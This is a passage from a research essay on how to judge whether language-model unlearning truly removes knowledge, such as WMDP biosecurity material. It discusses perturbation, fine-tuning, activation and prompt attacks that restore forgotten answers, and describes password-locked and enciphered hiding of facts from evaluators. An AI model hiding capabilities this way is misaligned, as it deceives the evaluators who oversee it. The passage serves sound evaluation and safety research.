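1. A perturbation within the radius restored performance on the forgotten material.
2. The perturbation did not bring the material in with it.
3. The model could not have worked the material out from its other knowledge.
4. Therefore the unlearned weights carried the information.

The search establishes only line 1. The main objection is that computing the perturbation from the forget set uses the answers and may write them into the weights.

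Even a perturbation within a small radius could supply the answers itself. The answers to the 1,273 four-option questions in WMDP-Bio amount to about 2,500 bits. A perturbation that moves each of seven billion weights up or down by 0.00001 has a length of only 0.84, but the directions of those moves could encode seven billion bits. The radius limits how far the outputs can move, though the limit may be loose. In the earlier example with log-odds, a perturbation of length 0.5 raised the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 40% in a model that had never learned the answer.

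Held-out facts answer the objection best. The evaluator computes the perturbation from one group of forgotten facts, T, and scores the model on an independent group, V. Let W be the perturbed weights and Y the answer to a question in V. The evaluator computes W from the unlearned weights U(θ) and from T, and no computation can add information about Y that its inputs lack, so

$$I(W;Y)\ \le\ I(U(\theta),T;\,Y)\ =\ I(T;Y) + I(U(\theta);\,Y \mid T)$$

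The last term is the information that the unlearned weights give about Y to someone who already has T. If the facts are independent, I(T;Y) is zero, so at any radius, anything the perturbed weights reveal about Y came from the unlearned weights. A large enough radius always includes the original model, but a search guided only by T could reach it only by luck or by using information in the unlearned weights. Deeb and Roger therefore consider it an advantage of their design that the evaluator can fine-tune at length without reteaching the facts in V.

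Two results come close to this design. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made Zephyr-7B unlearn the biosecurity and cybersecurity material in WMDP together, using variants of RMU that push activations in a chosen direction. After they fine-tuned one version on five cybersecurity texts, its accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 26.8% to 58.1%, close to the 63.9% it had before unlearning. Five cybersecurity texts cannot have taught it that much biology. But three other versions stayed below 35% after the same fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that a single gradient step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio by more than 25 points for six of eight unlearning methods.

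When nobody can assemble independent facts, the evaluator can run the same search, with the same data and radius, on a retrained baseline. Extra recovery in the unlearned model is then the evidence that information remained. *Lost but not erased* (2026) shows how much this comparison can matter, although it measures training steps instead of a radius. Speech models that had learned German and then lost it after a switch to another language regained 70% accuracy in German in 14.3% fewer steps than models with no experience of German. The old knowledge left a trace, but most of the regained accuracy was new learning. The models that had lost German also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had lost English instead, so the advantage does not come from having switched languages before.

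### Cases that the controls leave open

The model may be able to work out the forgotten material. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tested whether three language models could rediscover 20 well-known algorithms after unlearning them. Without hints, the models recovered 11 of the 20 between them. More detailed hints helped, and at one level of detail the unlearned versions of one model recovered more on average than the original did. Leftover memory cannot explain a score above the original's, so the hints and the model's general ability must account for part of the recovery.

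Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained baseline of the same general ability would show whether it had rediscovered the algorithms, because the baseline would rediscover them too. Equal recovery in the two models would be consistent with the data-based definition of unlearning, but it would not reassure a developer worried about weapons knowledge, because the unlearned model could still regain that knowledge.

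WMDP has no retrained baseline, so an evaluator who uses its biosecurity material to search for a perturbation has no control unless they split the questions into independent groups. Even with a baseline, comparing the unlearned and retrained models at the same radius is fair only if their weights have comparable scales. The retrained model may also be harder to fine-tune for reasons unrelated to the forgotten material.

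By the mutual-information criterion, removal has failed if someone can infer the removed facts from what remains in the weights, because the weights still carry information about those facts. Suppose a model has lost everything about Harry Potter, but its remaining knowledge of British children's fiction constrains the missing facts so closely that a few examples are enough to recover the rest. Or suppose a method has replaced every true statement with its opposite, so that anyone who notices can reverse them. Recovery would be quick in both cases, and removal would have failed, although a critic might object that the facts themselves had gone.

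### Whether a perturbed model is a new model

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, object to changing the weights at all, arguing that editing or fine-tuning effectively produces a new model instead of probing the unlearned one. They change only the prompt in their experiments.

Removal concerns what the weights contain, and an evaluator can find that out by computing with them. The perturbed model is a different model, so its outputs do not show how the unlearned model behaves, but they can show what its weights contained. Similarly, the text in a compressed file is there before a program decompresses it. By the inequality for held-out facts, changing the weights cannot create information about Y. The recovered material must therefore have come from the unlearned weights unless the change itself supplied it, which is the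 possibility that the controls address.

The objection is stronger as a point about risk. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning, its users can change only their prompts. Recovering the information by changing the weights then shows that the model still contains it, but not that a user could get it.

### From no recovery to removal

The argument from a failure to recover needs more premises.

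1. The search found no perturbation within the radius that restored the forgotten material.
2. If such a perturbation existed, the search would have found it.
3. If the weights carried the information, some perturbation within the radius would have made the model use it.
4. The questions used for scoring would have registered the improvement.
5. Therefore the weights do not carry the information.

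Deeb and Roger's formal goal shows how demanding this is. They define the best unlearning method as the one that minimises

$$\max_{A}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(A_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\big]$$

where A ranges over every attack that uses the weights and the facts in T, and the average is over random ways of splitting the facts. An evaluator tries a handful of attacks, so the measured recovery can fall well short of this maximum.

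Dang and colleagues' results show how far short a reasonable attack can fall. They made four unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, each by pushing the activations in a different direction, either random or associated with truthfulness, sentiment or refusal. The table gives each version's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, on which the original model scored 63.9%.

| Test | Random | Truthfulness | Sentiment | Refusal |
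|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 29.7% | 26.5% | 26.2% |
| Reading answers from the last layer's activations | 26.8% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 26.6% |
| Automated prompt search | 30.1% | 33.1% | 26.3% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | 59.0% | 25.3% | 29.1% | 44.8% |
| Removing weights tied to the unlearning | 57.2% | 56.1% | 49.9% | 47.6% |
| Weight edit that cancels the shift in activations | 62.8% | 62.8% | 63.8% | 62.5% |

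An evaluator who tried only the five-sample fine-tuning on the truthfulness version would have found no remaining knowledge, although a different edit restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. That edit uses the original model, which outsiders may not have, but removing weights also worked and did not require the original model. Fine-tuning on more samples also restored the knowledge.

Dang and colleagues suggest that the prompt search mostly failed because unlearning had made its gradients uninformative. A search over weights can fail for the same reason. In the earlier three-weight network, the gradient was zero although one weight still stored the answer. Training a model against the search can produce the same result.

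If unlearning has hidden each fact separately, testing on held-out facts may not reveal the information that remains, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. An evaluator could instead use the answers in V to search for a perturbation, but this might teach the model those answers, so the evaluator would have to rely on the comparison with a retrained baseline. Restoring many separately hidden facts also takes a larger perturbation, which may exceed the radius. If each fact returns when its own weight moves by 0.1, restoring 1,000 of them at once takes a perturbation of length 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2. Even a single fact may lie beyond the radius if unlearning has moved the weights far enough.

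A model can pass the test with the facts intact if they are hidden behind a password. In the network with output a·max(b, 0), suppose b is −5 for ordinary prompts and 1 for prompts containing the password. A search that uses ordinary prompts finds nothing within a radius of 5, but anyone with the password gets the full output without changing a weight. In current language models, long fine-tuning would probably break such a lock, because Che and colleagues report that even defences designed to resist tampering are easy to undo. If developers learn to build models that resist fine-tuning, a failure to recover will become weaker evidence of removal.

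A cipher is a harder case for the test, since it leaves no usable facts to unlock. Suppose a developer encrypts the 2,546 bits of WMDP-Bio answers with a 128-bit key and stores the result in the weights but keeps the key elsewhere. If the answers were chosen at random, the weights still carry at least 2,418 bits about them, because only the key is missing. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys and no gradient that leads to the right one, so no feasible search would recover anything. With a random key as long as the answers, the mutual information between the weights and the answers would be exactly zero. The weights would then count as free of the information by that measure, although the key's owner could read all of it. Ordinary unlearning is very unlikely to produce a cipher by accident, so the case matters mainly if the developer has a reason to deceive the evaluator.

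Finally, the evaluator may ask the wrong questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares direct questions with multi-hop ones, which require the model to combine several facts. It covers five unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, and most of the models recovered more on the multi-hop questions. A score based only on direct questions would have understated how much information remained.

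### How much a failure to recover should count

An evaluator can first try the search on models in which facts were deliberately suppressed, as Deeb and Roger did with invented birthdays. Suppose the search succeeds on 90% of these models and appears to succeed on 5% of models that never knew the facts. A failure to recover is then 9.5 times as likely after removal as after suppression (0.95 divided by 0.10). Someone who gave removal a 20% chance should raise that to about 70% after the search fails.

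If the search detects only 30% of the suppressed models, the ratio drops to 1.4 and the probability rises only to about 25%. Both calculations assume that the real unlearning method hides information in roughly the same way as the artificial one, which is the hardest assumption to justify. Facts learned in a brief fine-tuning run may also be easier to remove than facts from original training, as seems to have been the case with the birthdays.

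### What other tests can catch

Unrestricted fine-tuning can find information outside the perturbation radius and can follow a curved path to it. But it can also teach the model more new information, so held-out facts or a baseline are more important. It can still miss enciphered information or facts that are hidden separately.

Some tests change a model's activations and leave its weights alone. However, adding the same vector to a layer's output for every input is equivalent to changing a constant term in that layer, so it is also one kind of weight perturbation. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) built such vectors from authors in the retain set, so they contained none of the forgotten facts, and added them to the activations of unlearned models. The models recovered forgotten knowledge, and they recovered much less with comparison vectors. The comparison matters because the reported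 recovery is the highest over many vector strengths, and picking the best of many attempts can make even a useless vector look effective.

Changing the prompt comes closest to what ordinary users can do. It can also unlock a password-locked model if the evaluator happens to find the password. Zhang, Qian and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt telling the model to focus on the keywords the original model had relied on. This recovered an average of 51.2% of the forgotten answers about BBC news articles and 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books. On the news articles, the rate ranged from 9.5% after RMU to 83.3% after task-vector subtraction.

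Their WMDP results are harder to interpret. They tried several combinations of keywords for each question, and if one correct answer is enough to count as a success, three independent random guesses among four options would succeed 58% of the time. The reported rates for five of the methods were between 39.6% and 65.2%, so they would need to run the same test on a model that never knew the answers to tell remembered answers from lucky guesses.

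An optimised prompt, like an optimised perturbation, can encode an answer. Che and colleagues guard against this by searching for one piece of text that works with every question, which leaves little room to encode individual answers.

For images, *The Unseen Threat* measures what it calls residual knowledge by making slightly altered copies of a forgotten image and calculating

$$r = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

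where x′ is a randomly altered copy, y is the correct label, m is the unlearned network and a is the retrained one. If the unlearned network recognises 60% of the copies and the retrained network 50%, r is 1.2. Random noise does not contain the label, so it cannot teach the network anything.

At a noise level of about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images showed residual knowledge. Fine-tuning on the retain set left the ratio r about as high as in the original network. Gradient ascent pushed r below 1 even without noise, which suggests that it damaged the network rather than cleanly removing the information. On a smaller dataset, one method came within 1.4 points of the baseline's accuracy on the forgotten images, yet its r was above 1. But two networks retrained with different random seeds would also disagree about some altered images, so a high r for one image and one pair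 of networks is weak evidence. The average over many images and several runs is more informative.

### Whether one test predicts another

Che and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn WMDP-Bio material, saved eight versions from each run, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They tested these with five attacks that change the prompt and six that change the activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the original model and for the best version from each of four methods.

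| Model | No test | Best prompt test | Best weight or activation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory (trains the model to imitate ignorance) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (the Circuit Breakers method) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance (trains the model against fine-tuning) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

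Representation rerouting looks almost as resistant as tamper attack resistance on the prompt tests alone, but the weight and activation tests separate them by 30 points. Tamper attack resistance also cut the model's score on a test of long answers from 0.78 to 0.12.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt test on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute contributed a private prompt-based test that most of the research team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this test on 60 models and recovered less on the other five. Fine-tuning is therefore a cautious estimate of what prompts can recover, but not a strict upper limit.

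Predicting the exact amount is harder. Che and colleagues used results from four tests at a time to predict the worst result from any prompt test. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 with prompt tests alone and 0.83 when they included weight and activation tests, so the share of variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%. All 65 models descend from one original and most are successive versions from the same runs, so there are fewer than 65 independent cases.

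The predictions also carried over poorly to different questions. When Che and colleagues used the institute's biology evaluation instead of WMDP-Bio, most weight and activation tests had little predictive value beyond the WMDP-Bio score. Only two tests, removing weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text, still showed a clear relationship.

How well a model can reconstruct images close to a forgotten one can also predict whether the forgotten image will return later. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted 300 faces one after another from an image generator. With one method, 54% of the faces it had at first forgotten were back by the end, although nobody had reused the deleted images. For each face, they had also measured how much better the model could reconstruct a slightly altered copy than the face itself. When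 a face that returned was compared with one that did not, the returning face scored higher 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the method, where chance is 50%. The measure can therefore help decide which deletions to check again, but it is too unreliable to certify any one of them.

### The strongest conclusion from each result

The table is for cases where the evaluator reports the radius, the data and the search method. A "never-trained model" is a retrained baseline or another model that never learned the material.

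| Result | Strongest conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The material returns, but the search used the same answers and there is no control | A change of this size can make the model give the answers. The weights may or may not have carried them. |
| The material returns, and a never-trained model recovers much less in the same search at an equal radius and comparable scale | The unlearned weights probably kept some of the information. |
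| The material returns equally well in a never-trained model | The recovery is no evidence that anything from the forget set remained. The model may still be able to learn or work out the material easily. |
| Independent held-out facts return, well above the score of a never-trained model | The unlearned weights carried those facts, whatever the radius. |
| A prompt or activation change that contains none of the answers brings them back, and a never-trained model does not respond in the same way | The weights carried the information, and someone can reach it without changing them. |
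| Nothing returns, and nobody has checked the search on suppressed facts | This search failed at this radius. |
| Nothing returns, but the same search recovers deliberately suppressed facts in a similar model | Information hidden in a similar way within this radius is probably absent. |
| The unlearned model recovers less than a never-trained model | Unlearning has made the material harder to learn or damaged the model. This does not show removal. |
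| A weight search finds nothing, but another test with suitable controls succeeds | The information remains, and the weight search missed it. |
| Nothing returns in checked searches at several radii, long fine-tuning, activation changes or varied questions | Removal is plausible, and anything left is hard to reach by known methods. A cipher would give the same result. |
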